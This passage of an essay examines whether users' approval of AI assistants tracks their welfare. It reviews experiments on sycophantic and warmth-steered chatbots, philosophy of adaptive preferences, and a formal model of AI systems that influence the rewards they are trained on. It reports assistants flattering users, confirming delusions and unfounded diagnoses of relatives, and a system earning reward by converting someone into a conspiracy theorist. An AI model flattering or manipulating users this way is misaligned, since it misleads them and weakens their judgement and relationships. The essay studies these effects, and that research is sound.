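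The group with non-personal topics used the same assistant for the same month and hardly changed, so familiarity with ChatGPT cannot explain the shift. Something about the personal conversations must have mattered, and a small number of them may be enough. When people chose their own topics, a language model classified only 9.6 per cent of their conversations as emotional support, against 43.1 per cent in the personal group, yet the share ticking the chatbot rose almost as much. (Their drop in ticking a human was not significantly larger than the non-personal group's.) This fits what Shi and colleagues argue in a policy paper, that people often stumble into emotional support. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry they are, gets a kind reply, and is then more likely to come back with the next upset. They call this path dependence, because earlier choices influence later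 ones.

However, the groups already differed on the first day, when 31.6 per cent of the personal group selected the chatbot, compared with 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. Random assignment rarely produces so large a gap between groups of about 330. Dropout may explain it, since more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled did not reach the final analysis, mostly because they missed daily tasks or surveys. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were especially likely to quit when they had to do it every day, those left in the personal group would have been the ones who minded it less. The researchers adjusted for initial preferences, which addresses the unequal start but not selective dropout.

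Participants also reported only what they would choose, and nobody tracked whom they actually turned to. In their own analysis of the experiment, Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on their four main outcomes, which included loneliness and socialising with real people. So participants' stated preference changed without any detectable change in their social lives, at least within a month.

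A second experiment varied how the assistant behaved. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. The analysis of the longest study covered 1,364 adults from a sample that matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. A fourth group had no assigned AI. The conversations were about possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that automatic agreement could do some harm.

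Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. On average they remained more inclined to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among people with the sycophantic assistant than among those with the neutral one. This is a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.19). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the sycophantic assistant would have the smaller gap about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference between the groups.

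Ibrahim and colleagues write that users "became" nearly as likely to ask the assistant, but the difference appeared early and then persisted. The study also has no matching measurement from before the experiment, because the first survey covered AI chatbots in general and the weekly ones covered the participant's own assistant. The comparison shows that people would sooner consult an agreeable assistant than a neutral one, but not that each further week drew them away from their friends.

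### What people find out about the assistant

Beliefs about AI can change within minutes. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. A computer then assigned each person a partner largely at random, regardless of their stated preference, and the pair exchanged messages for five minutes. Both AI and human partners had instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

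After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. They also found it about half a point less judgemental than expected. Those who had wanted a human now rated the AI's support as highly as those who chose the AI had before talking to it. Trying the AI changed their beliefs about it, which is an ordinary way for beliefs to change.

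The experience also affected their next choice. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those assigned to talk to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for a future emotional experience, compared with 45.5 per cent of those assigned to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. In their data, however, most of the gap seems to come from the group assigned to a person, whose preference for AI fell by almost 17 points from 62.2 per cent before the conversation. In the group assigned to the AI, it rose by only about two points, from 67.7 per cent.

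| Assigned partner | Preferred an AI before | Preferred an AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

These comparisons are rough because the first question offered "another participant" and the later one "a human stranger". The researchers also left out failed conversations, which were more common with human partners, so the people who remained had mostly met a stranger who stayed and replied. Even so, the larger shift was towards people. Participants found strangers 1.23 points less judgemental than they had expected, a bigger difference from expectations than any they reported for the AI. If path dependence works in both directions like this, it looks much like learning, in which people try something, find it better than they feared, and become more willing to try it again.

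In the same experiments, people who wanted the AI and got it enjoyed the conversation more, felt more empathy from it and were more satisfied than people who had wanted a human and got the AI. But when the researchers used a language model to grade the AI's messages, they found no difference in empathy between the messages sent to the two groups. People who choose an AI may differ from others in other ways, so their preference may not be what raised their ratings. If it is, a user who comes to prefer an assistant will also start to rate it more highly, even if its replies don't improve.

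### What people come to think of their friends

In two of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues examined the third row of the table of invented scores, a lower opinion of the friend. In the first, 592 people named someone they would normally ask about a personal situation, discussed it once with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects are small, and they are only predictions. Nobody checked whether the conversation with the friend took place or was hard work.

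In the three-week study, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for those with the neutral one (d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with others or feel significantly less understood by the people they knew. But people with the neutral assistant felt more understood by humans than by the AI by 0.56 points, and this margin was only 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the narrower margin accounts for about 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. On this account, participants' friends were as understanding as before but seemed less so compared with an assistant that was always understanding.

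That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation, because the researchers randomised which assistant people got, not how understood they felt. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, one of many, so the 0.19-point difference needs replicating before anyone relies on it much. Another possible explanation is that the assistant turned users against the people they quarrelled with by taking the users' side. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more. Three weeks of such conversations might do so, particularly since the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused than the other assistants' advice.

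These results isolate the effect of affirmation because the comparison is with a neutral assistant. They don't show whether people who use a fairly candid assistant would think less of their friends. The effects were no stronger among participants with weaker social ties, so they do not seem to be limited to lonely people.

It is unclear whether this change of view is a mistake. Some users may discover that their friends are poor listeners, and may benefit from knowing it. But an assistant that affirms whatever it hears sets a standard that an honest friend cannot meet, since the friend will sometimes think the user is wrong. A user who rates the friend lower for this mistakes candour for a failure to understand.

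Effects on social life may take longer than three weeks to appear. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. The study found that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots and that doing so may make them lonelier. Separating these two effects requires random assignment, and the experiments that used it lasted a month at most.

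### Wanting more while liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out). The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether something similar happens with AI that tries to form a relationship with its user.

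The researchers made an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of numbers in its internal activity while it wrote. When they added the pattern, the model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and took a friendly interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could set the strength precisely, and users could not easily talk the model out of its assigned manner. They assigned each of 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to one of five strengths. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated UK policy.

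The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Steady |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
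| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Not tracked weekly |

On average, liking and wanting diverged. People found the warm versions a little less engaging with each session and felt less understood by them, but were sadder to stop. They also came to like the cold versions more over the weeks. The divergence is hard to explain as learning, because as people discover how good a product is, their enjoyment of it and their desire for it should rise or fall together.

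The gap was modest, however. Engagement with the warm versions fell by about three points out of 100 over the month, and they were still the more engaging ones at the end. The measure of wanting also has a flaw. Participants said every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, and the rise came mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access permanently rather than for a weekend. Part of the increase may therefore reflect the permanent loss of access, although this alone would not explain why the increase was steeper for the warmer versions.

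Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by their trends. In 23.0 per cent of people, sadness at stopping rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. But both trends are noisy, so some people would fall into this group by chance, and 13.8 per cent showed the reverse pattern. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. One additional person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of about four percentage points. Among people who had a warm version and also discussed emotional topics, it was one additional person for every 11.

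Repeated use seems to matter. In a parallel experiment, 1,506 people talked to one of the same versions in a single session. When they answered questions again about a month later, the AI's warmth made no significant difference to their intention to seek AI companionship. The shift that Shi and colleagues recorded right after a five-minute chat may also fade, though they asked a different question.

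Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment felt more understood by their assistant as time went on, most of all by the sycophantic one, whereas those in Kirk and colleagues' British experiment felt less understood. This may be because the two teams used different models and questions, and half of the British participants were debating policy. People may also tire of an assistant's warmth sooner than they tire of its agreement. The two effects are difficult to separate in the British data, because making the model warmer also made it much more sycophantic.

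Sycophancy can appeal to people without weeks of exposure. In the last of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people had three exchanges with each of the three styles, without labels, and then picked the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic style 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The assistant had little time to change what anyone wanted, so most of these people presumably already liked being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues' single-conversation experiments also showed that an assistant can earn approval by satisfying a preference people already have.

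A quick trial may still poorly predict what people will like later. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences in single interactions, when a warm manner is most appealing. In their study, the warm version's advantage in engagement over the cold one was nearly three times as large on the first day as on the twentieth.

### Why a changed preference is not yet a harm

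People who come to prefer an assistant for personal problems may be better informed. Like Elster's farm worker who has got to know the city, someone who has confided in ChatGPT every day for a month knows more about it than someone who has only heard of it. They may have found that it answers at midnight, doesn't pass on what they say to mutual friends, and helps them put a worry into words. If they then confide less in a sister, both may be content with that.

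Evidence of harm would have to come from how people fared, and the experiments found little effect in either direction. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no difference between users of the warm and cold versions on validated scales of depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. This seems to be because the policy group improved, since the emotional group ended up no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. That last comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a single session or a month of use.

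Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that the three styles did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. They cite a related paper, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which found that the advice did not improve people's well-being. Following advice is a stronger sign of trust than a thumbs-up, because the user has to give something up to do it. But following advice is not a change in what people want, since they can act on advice from a source they would not choose again. If people act on advice and are no better off afterwards, neither their approval nor their compliance is good evidence that the advice helped.

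The lack of a benefit does not prove that users were wrong to value the conversations. Someone may be glad of help with an awkward email without expecting it to lower their score on a depression scale a month later. These scales also measure how people feel, so they would not show whether someone had lost the ability to handle a quarrel alone, a loss that would concern Nussbaum.

Some of the changes in participants' beliefs probably didn't come from learning, though. After a month of use, people who had talked to Kirk and colleagues' warm versions were more inclined than the others to believe that AI assistants really are conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100, although most participants still doubted it. Both groups had used the same underlying model, and the researchers had changed only how warm its manner was. A model that says it has feelings because someone adjusted a setting gives its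 user no good reason to believe that AI systems in general have them.

A feeling of being understood may mislead in a similar way. When an assistant agrees with a user about a row with their mother, the user learns that talking to it is pleasant and may wrongly conclude that it has grasped what happened. In the three-week study, users of the sycophantic assistant rated the conversations as more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice than users of the neutral one. If they came to prefer the assistant because they mistook agreement for insight, their preference rests on an error, even if what they want from a confidant has not changed.

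These experiments are least able to detect the change in the bottom row of the table of invented scores, where the user comes to care less about candour. Shi and colleagues came close to measuring it. Before the conversation, they asked participants how much emotional support, freedom from judgement, confidentiality and good advice each mattered in choosing whom to talk to. Afterwards they asked how well the partner had provided these things, but not how much each now mattered. If participants' priorities had stayed the same while their choices moved towards the AI, learning would be the better explanation. Evidence that they had begun to care less about good advice and more about not feeling judged would have directly supported preference shaping.

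## Are these ratings adaptive preferences or something else?

Nobody has yet shown that people who use an assistant for weeks come to care less about candour. So it remains unclear whether users who approve of disempowering conversations have adaptive preferences at all. The argument for distrusting their ratings on that ground has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users rate disempowering conversations above average.
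2. Those ratings express adaptive preferences.
3. Adaptive preferences do not track welfare.
4. So those ratings do not track welfare.

The Claude data support the first premise, at least for conversations that could disempower users. The second premise is much weaker. It is probably true of some users, but false belief and enjoyment explain many of the ratings better. The conclusion still holds for some ratings, because approval that depends on a false belief is poor evidence of benefit, whether or not the user's preferences have adapted.

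*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contains a broader version of the third premise. If an AI system can change how noticeable or strong a person's preferences are, how the person ranks them, or which options seem feasible, the fact that people use or buy it does not by itself show that it benefits them. Elster's mechanism involves only what seems feasible, so someone who accepts the broader premise could distrust ratings without showing that anyone's preferences had adapted. But they would still have to show that the assistant had changed what users want, and the experiments on regular use offer little direct evidence of that.

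### Preferred over what?

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that some supposed adaptive preferences are not adaptive. Suppose a teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to write great music and takes up philosophy. If she only prefers philosophy to law, her preferences haven't adapted, because she always ranked them that way. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to rank philosophy above composing, so that she would choose it even if she could become a great composer.

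Enoch reserves the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that changed because of what a person could or could not have. The person must be ranking the same options as before, and the limits on what they can have must not have changed how good those options are. Someone who stops seeing a therapist because the fee has doubled is responding to the price. If they still think therapy is better than talking to an AI assistant, as they may, their preference has not adapted.

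A thumbs-up does not show which alternatives the user ranks below the assistant. A lonely user's preference is adaptive in Enoch's sense only if they have come to rank the assistant above a friend because they have no friend to ask. Otherwise they may have made a reasonable choice among poor options, which is how Baber reads Nussbaum's cases.

People can also become content without changing what they prefer. Enoch cites the philosopher Railton on people with permanent colostomy bags. They report higher well-being than they had expected, and higher than people with temporary bags do, but they would still rather live without one. An approval rating is closer to a report of contentment than to a ranking of alternatives. An isolated user could give every reply a thumbs-up and still prefer to talk to a good friend if they had one.

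The Claude data give a rough idea of how many users have nowhere else to turn. Sharma and colleagues found 3,850 conversations in their December sample in which the user relied on the assistant to a moderate or severe degree. In about a quarter of these, or roughly 960, other sources of support were missing or estranged, or the user had rejected them. Even if all 960 were among the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, they would make up only about 7 per cent of that group. If all those users had pressed thumbs-up and the rest had done so at the baseline rate of 79.8 per cent, they would have raised the group's approval by about 1.5 points.

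This calculation is only illustrative, because some isolated users never mention their isolation and the ratings come from a different sample. But adaptation to having no one else cannot explain most of the excess approval unless the true excess is very small or many more users are isolated than the transcripts show.

Some heavily reliant users did talk the way Elster would expect of people whose preferences have adapted. They dismissed their families as no help, or said that therapy had failed them for six years. But six years of unsuccessful therapy is also a good reason to think poorly of therapy. A transcript seldom shows whether a user is disparaging something because they can't have it or describing their experience of it.

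### False belief

Enoch gives the example of a low-paid Walmart employee who believes that America offers unlimited opportunity and votes accordingly, although nobody in the employee's family has ever gone to college. These votes follow from a factual mistake. They need not involve any adaptation, and better information might be enough to change them.

The fox also has a false belief, that the grapes are sour. But he acquired it because he could not reach them, which is no evidence about how they taste, so Enoch still counts his preference as adaptive. Whether a preference is adaptive thus depends on how the belief behind it arose, and the same is true for users. Someone who decides that their brother is not worth talking to because he has stopped returning calls resembles the fox, whereas someone who decides it because an assistant has diagnosed the brother as a narcissist has relied on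 bad evidence.

In the Claude conversations, bad evidence seems to have been the more common problem, often as confident claims about other people's thoughts. Sharma and colleagues also describe users who believed they were prophets, time-travellers or divine beings. They treated each confirmation from Claude as independent support, and often cited agreement from other AI systems as further proof. Their approval made sense given their beliefs, because an assistant that had helped them discover a cosmic mission would deserve a thumbs-up.

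### Enjoyment in a first conversation

Many people enjoy hearing that they are right. If they rate an agreeable assistant highly within minutes of first using it, they cannot have adapted to long use of it.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested first conversations of this kind. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model, assigned at random. Written instructions made one version put accuracy ahead of agreement and made two sycophantic to different degrees, while the fourth had no special instructions. Discussions averaged between three and four exchanges, with a maximum of seven.

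In a separate test, the researchers asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. The table shows those results next to the participants' ratings, which used five-point scales.

| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Lead over accuracy-first version: respect | Lead over accuracy-first version: satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – |
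| No special instructions | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any other version, although its instructions told it to stay respectful. They never saw the factual test, so they did not knowingly choose inaccuracy. They also did not rate extra sycophancy significantly higher than the model's ordinary behaviour. People may mind contradiction more than they enjoy extra flattery. Participants ended less confident in their opinion in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6 per cent for the version without special instructions. Losing confidence may be part of what they disliked, though the experiment did not test that. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain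 acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement.

The timing rules out adaptation to this assistant, but participants who already used chatbots were probably used to agreement from them. Even without special instructions, the model agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time in one test where 50 per cent would have been neutral. Regular users may have rated the accuracy-first version lower partly because it was unfamiliar. Comparing them with people who had never used a chatbot would help settle this.

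Earlier deprivation could also matter. People whose parents or partners seldom took their side may value an assistant's agreement more than most people do. Random assignment should have spread them across the groups, so differences in past support are unlikely to have produced the gap in ratings. But they could explain why agreement pleases some people so much. If so, the gap should be wider among people who have had little support. Ibrahim and colleagues found no stronger effects of sycophancy among people with weak social ties, but they measured people's satisfaction with their social lives, not their ratings of replies.

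Even if the gap did turn out to be wider in that group, adaptation would not be the obvious explanation, because a person who longs for approval and is delighted to get some has not stopped wanting it. They may still have adapted in another way, by giving up hope of approval from people who know them. To establish that, researchers would have to ask users about their relationships with those people, since a thumbs-up rates only the reply.

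### Manipulation

If flattery works on users without their noticing, their approval may result from manipulation. Elster distinguishes manipulation from adaptation, while Colburn's test for covert influence covers both. Colburn also applies the test to someone whom a cult has brainwashed into joining. The cult meant to recruit her, whereas an assistant may flatter without anyone having decided that it should. This difference matters more for assigning blame than for interpreting the rating, because the user's stated reason fails to explain their approval whether or not anyone intended the flattery.

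Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. The reply has some force when it comes to welfare. Unnoticed flattery might lead a shy person to start talking through their problems, and the habit might help them for years. A hidden influence gives an analyst reason to question the user's explanation, but it does not show whether the conversation helped the user.

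### Informed deference

Some users knowingly let an assistant decide or write for them. Informed deference here means that the user understands the assistant's relevant faults, has other options, and can take the task back. For example, a divorced father who dreads writing to his former wife about the children's holidays might give an assistant the dates and the points he will not concede. He knows that it tends to take his side, so he also asks how she might read the message, and he checks the draft before sending it. His thumbs-up is a reasonable judgement about a service he understands.

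Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". In the transcripts they describe, most users seem less careful than the father, and a few said they could no longer think for themselves. But users pushed back more often when the assistant scripted their actions than when it judged right and wrong, so at least some of them were still checking what it wrote.

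Enoch's account of autonomy separates sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter, from nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments. The father has both, provided that the messages express what he cares about. But Enoch also describes a cult member who follows all of the leader's detailed rules and never questions them. This person may have chosen this life freely and be fully responsible for it, yet still be less autonomous in living it. Informed deference about a few messages is therefore quite different from informed deference about everything, although users may give both a thumbs-up.

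### Five users

The table applies Elster's and Nussbaum's accounts to five users who all give the assistant high ratings.

| User | Adaptive for Elster? | A concern for Nussbaum? | Likeliest reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated, with no one else to ask | Yes, if they no longer want anyone else | Yes | Best available option, or adaptation |
| Newcomer who enjoys flattery | No | Not on this evidence | Enjoyment |
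| Long-term user who now finds friends tiring | Not while the friends are available | Yes, if they can no longer sustain friendships | A changed standard of comparison |
| Person who knowingly delegates difficult messages | No | Only if they can no longer write them | Informed deference |
| User convinced of a conspiracy the assistant confirmed | No | Yes, if it damages their reasoning or relationships | False belief |

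For Elster, the isolated user has adapted only if their wish for company has faded because they couldn't have it. If they still wish someone would call, they have not adapted, however grateful they are to the assistant. Nussbaum would be concerned in either case, because the user lacks a real opportunity for friendship.

Enoch would also ask what caused the isolation, because he thinks adaptive preferences lack autonomy only when injustice helped to shape them. Suppose a scientist wintering at a polar station and a woman whose husband keeps her from her friends both come to think friends are overrated. Their thoughts may be identical, but on Enoch's view only the woman's preference lacks autonomy. Enoch adds that taking away someone's best option without improving the others would be "adding insult to injury", which would apply to a company that withdrew the assistant from the woman because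 it distrusted her ratings.

Neither Elster nor Nussbaum would find much to object to in the newcomer's preference for agreement. The newcomer had it long before opening the app, and one pleasant conversation has not taken away any of their abilities or opportunities. If the advice was bad, the problem is the advice and the newcomer's failure to notice that it was bad.

The two accounts differ most on the long-term user. Their friends are still there, so a lack of options doesn't explain why the user has lost interest in them, though comparison with an agreeable assistant might. Nussbaum can set aside how the preference arose and ask whether the user could still listen to a friend's complaints or tolerate a disagreement. If so, their preference for the assistant is much like any other change of taste. Otherwise, they have lost an important ability, even though no option was ever closed to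 them. Elster's account would apply later if neglected friends stopped calling and the user then decided that they had never been worth the trouble.

The person who delegates difficult messages may begin as an informed deferrer and slowly lose the ability to write them. Elster would still find no adaptation, since nothing pushed them into delegating. Nussbaum's assessment would change once they could no longer write the messages alone.

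The conspiracy believer's main problem is a false belief, which neither account of adaptive preference was designed to explain. Some users may hold such a belief because they want it to be true. A man whose career has stalled might like to think he has a secret mission, which Elster classes as wishful thinking and distinguishes from adaptation. Nussbaum could object to the damage to the man's practical reason, even though lifelong habit didn't cause it. Sharma and colleagues add that such distortions can compound, because a person who acts on a false belief changes their own situation. A believer who cuts off relatives he suspects of spying may end up with only the assistant to talk to. Adaptation could then follow, but it would result from the false belief and could not explain the first thumbs-up.

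The second premise is therefore plausible for some isolated users, but it fails as a general explanation of why disempowering conversations get high ratings. Nussbaum's account gives reason for concern about more people, but often because they have lost something, whether or not their preferences adapted to the loss.

### Is adaptation a red herring?

*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey, 2018) makes a more radical objection. It argues that when an adaptive preference is suspect, something other than its being adaptive explains why. Philosophers commonly treat adaptiveness itself as a reason for suspicion.

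We can test this on ratings by holding adaptation constant and varying the assistant's advice. Suppose two users have no one to talk to and have both come to think that friends are overrated. The first user's assistant gets the facts right and points out weaknesses in the user's story, while the second user's assistant confirms whatever the user suspects. Both users have adapted in the same way, but a thumbs-up from the second is much worse evidence of benefit. If the second user had plenty of friends and had never adapted to anything, their thumbs-up would be hardly more trustworthy. The quality of the advice and the user's ability to judge it account for nearly all the difference, as we would expect on Dorsey's view.

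*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) defends a narrower role for adaptation, arguing that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive mistake. People who make this mistake let the loss of an option change how much they think a consideration matters, even though the loss has no bearing on that. In one of its examples, a driver ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior because of a long commute. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, the driver may have to buy the elegant one, but the commute is just as long, so the driver has no reason to think fuel efficiency matters less.

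The same mistake is possible with confidants. Someone may value a friend's candour because they know they tend to deceive themselves. If the friend moves abroad and they start confiding in a flattering assistant, they may decide that candour was never so important. But they still deceive themselves as readily as before, so losing the friend gave them no reason to care less about candour. In this case, adaptation itself explains the mistake.

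Enoch reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, the money may make the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence about the stars. Likewise, the teenager who persuades herself that philosophy is better than composing, because it hurts to keep wanting a career she can't have, has responded to the benefits of a preference without learning anything about the two careers. Enoch calls such benefits reasons of the wrong kind.

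These replies show that adaptation can involve a real error, but the argument about ratings still fails. Enoch points out that an irrationally formed preference can still be a good one to have. The teenager may live a happier life if she stops regretting music, and a person under oppression may need to adapt to cope. So the third premise is too strong as well, because satisfying an adaptive preference may benefit the person who has it. Enoch's own explanation of lost autonomy appeals to injustice, which is the sort of further consideration Dorsey thinks critics rely on. Adaptation is still a useful clue, because a user who had no alternatives may have been easy to please.

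### The argument from false belief

The conclusion about ratings can do without adaptive preferences. A simpler argument runs:

1. Some users approve of a conversation because of a false belief that it encouraged.
2. The conversation would have seemed equally convincing to them, and they would have approved of it equally, whether it had informed or misled them.
3. Approval that would have been the same in either case is no evidence that the conversation informed them.
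4. So their approval is no evidence that the conversation benefited them by informing them.

The actualised cases of reality distortion support the first premise, since they scored above the baseline. The second premise is plausible for the same users. If a user asks whether a neighbour is spying on them and the assistant replies that the evidence confirms it, the user will be grateful whether or not the neighbour is spying, because they can't tell the two situations apart. The third premise follows from the definition of a welfare signal.

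Enoch thinks it is not obvious how a false belief affects the respect others owe a preference. The argument here does not depend on the answer, because even if others have good reason to let the user act on the belief, or at least not to interfere, the user's approval is no evidence that the belief is true.

This argument covers fewer ratings than the original was meant to. Actualised reality distortion was rare in the Claude data. Smaller errors are probably more common, since some participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook one-sided replies for objective ones. The argument also fails when the user approved for another reason. Someone might believe a conspiracy theory that the assistant endorsed but press thumbs-up because the assistant helped them fill in a tax form.

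An assistant's guesses about other people's motives are harder to judge because they may happen to be right. If an assistant tells a wife that her husband is "clearly a narcissist," an analyst reading the conversation cannot interview the husband. But the analyst can see that the assistant heard only the wife's side and would have sounded just as sure if the diagnosis were wrong, so her approval is not evidence that it is correct.

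The argument from false belief is also easier to apply. To establish that a user has adapted, someone would need to know what the user wanted years ago, what they could have had, and why they stopped wanting it. Enoch warns that finding this out may be practically impossible, and that the inquiry itself may be morally unacceptable. To check whether an assistant's claims went beyond its evidence, someone often needs only the conversation.

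This argument does not apply to the father who delegates his messages knowing what that involves, or to a newcomer who knows that the assistant is flattering them and enjoys it. Their ratings may accurately report what they got. An isolated user who received sound advice at three in the morning may also be right to approve of the conversation and still badly need someone else to talk to.

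## What happens when an assistant is trained on approval it has shaped?

When a company trains an assistant on approval ratings, those ratings help determine how the next version behaves. If the assistant has already changed the people who rate it, the training partly rewards it for that change. Users could end up approving of an assistant they would once have rejected.

### How the loop works

Suppose an assistant tends to tell people what to do about quarrels with their partners, and some users get used to this. A month later, the assistant asks them what they want from the relationship. They find the question evasive and press thumbs-down, then press thumbs-up when it next gives them instructions. The company trains a new version on these ratings, and the new version gives instructions more often, including to people who had never relied on them.

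The loop has three steps:

1. The assistant's replies change what users want, believe or expect.
2. The changed users rate replies by their new standards.
3. The company uses the ratings to train or choose the next version, whose replies change users again.

The loop can break at any step. The month-long experiments found modest changes in whom people would turn to, and much of this change looked like learning. Users who have changed may never leave a rating, and companies also train on material that discourages flattery. The loop could also spread a good change, if people who used a candid assistant came to value candour and rewarded it in their ratings.

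An assistant can also learn to flatter without changing users' preferences. If users already like flattery, they will rate it highly from the start. Most of the evidence about training on approval concerns this simpler process.

### Two assistants over two months

In a hypothetical example, a company has two assistants for personal problems. The Decider tells users what to do, and the Helper helps them decide for themselves. Users score each out of ten. After a month with the Decider, users like it more and have less patience with the Helper. A month with the Helper doesn't change how they feel about either assistant.

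| When users give the scores | Decider | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Month one | 6 | 7 |
| Month two, after using the Decider | 9 | 5 |
| Month two, after using the Helper | 6 | 7 |

If the company adds up the scores users give each month, the Decider earns 6 + 9 = 15 over two months and the Helper 7 + 7 = 14. If it judges both months by what users wanted at the start, the Helper wins by 14 to 12. Asking users at the end doesn't settle which is better because, as in Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, people endorse whatever they have ended up with. Those who had the Decider prefer it by 9 to 5, and those who had the Helper prefer the Helper by 7 to 6.

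The Decider's advantage grows with time. Over n months it earns 6 + 9(n − 1) points and the Helper earns 7n, so after a year the Decider leads by 105 to 84. A company that compared the two for only one month would have chosen the Helper.

The result also depends on how many users change. If some users keep their original scores whichever assistant they use, the Decider outscores the Helper over two months only if more than two-thirds of users change. Over a year, a little over a third is enough. If an assistant could tell which users would change, it could decide for them and help everyone else. It would then outscore the Helper even if only one user in a hundred would change.

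### Reward functions that an assistant can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze such cases in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that learns from reward. The system takes an action a in a state s, which leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). It tries to maximize its total reward, and the reward function R never changes.

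Carroll and colleagues allow it to change. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world;
- A, the actions open to the system;
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, where each θ includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to a step;
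- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that an action leads to the new world state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′.

The first step of the loop occurs in T, where an action can change the person as well as the world. In the example, users start in a cognitive state in which they score the assistants 6 and 7, and the Decider moves them to one in which they score them 9 and 5.

Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy (a rule for choosing actions) with an inaction policy (the system does nothing). A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of their later cognitive states. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that best achieves it influences the person.

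A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The choice between the two assistants is ambiguous in this sense because the Helper is better by the person's starting preferences and the Decider is better by the changed ones.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which earns the system a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure earns +100. The rewards cancel out after two rounds, and from the third round the system has a net gain from converting him.

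Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, where the change from one to the other is predictable and permanent. If the average reward available after the change exceeds the best available without it, a system that maximises the sum of moment-by-moment rewards and plans far enough ahead will favour causing the change. In the invented example, the average is 9 after the change and 7 without it.

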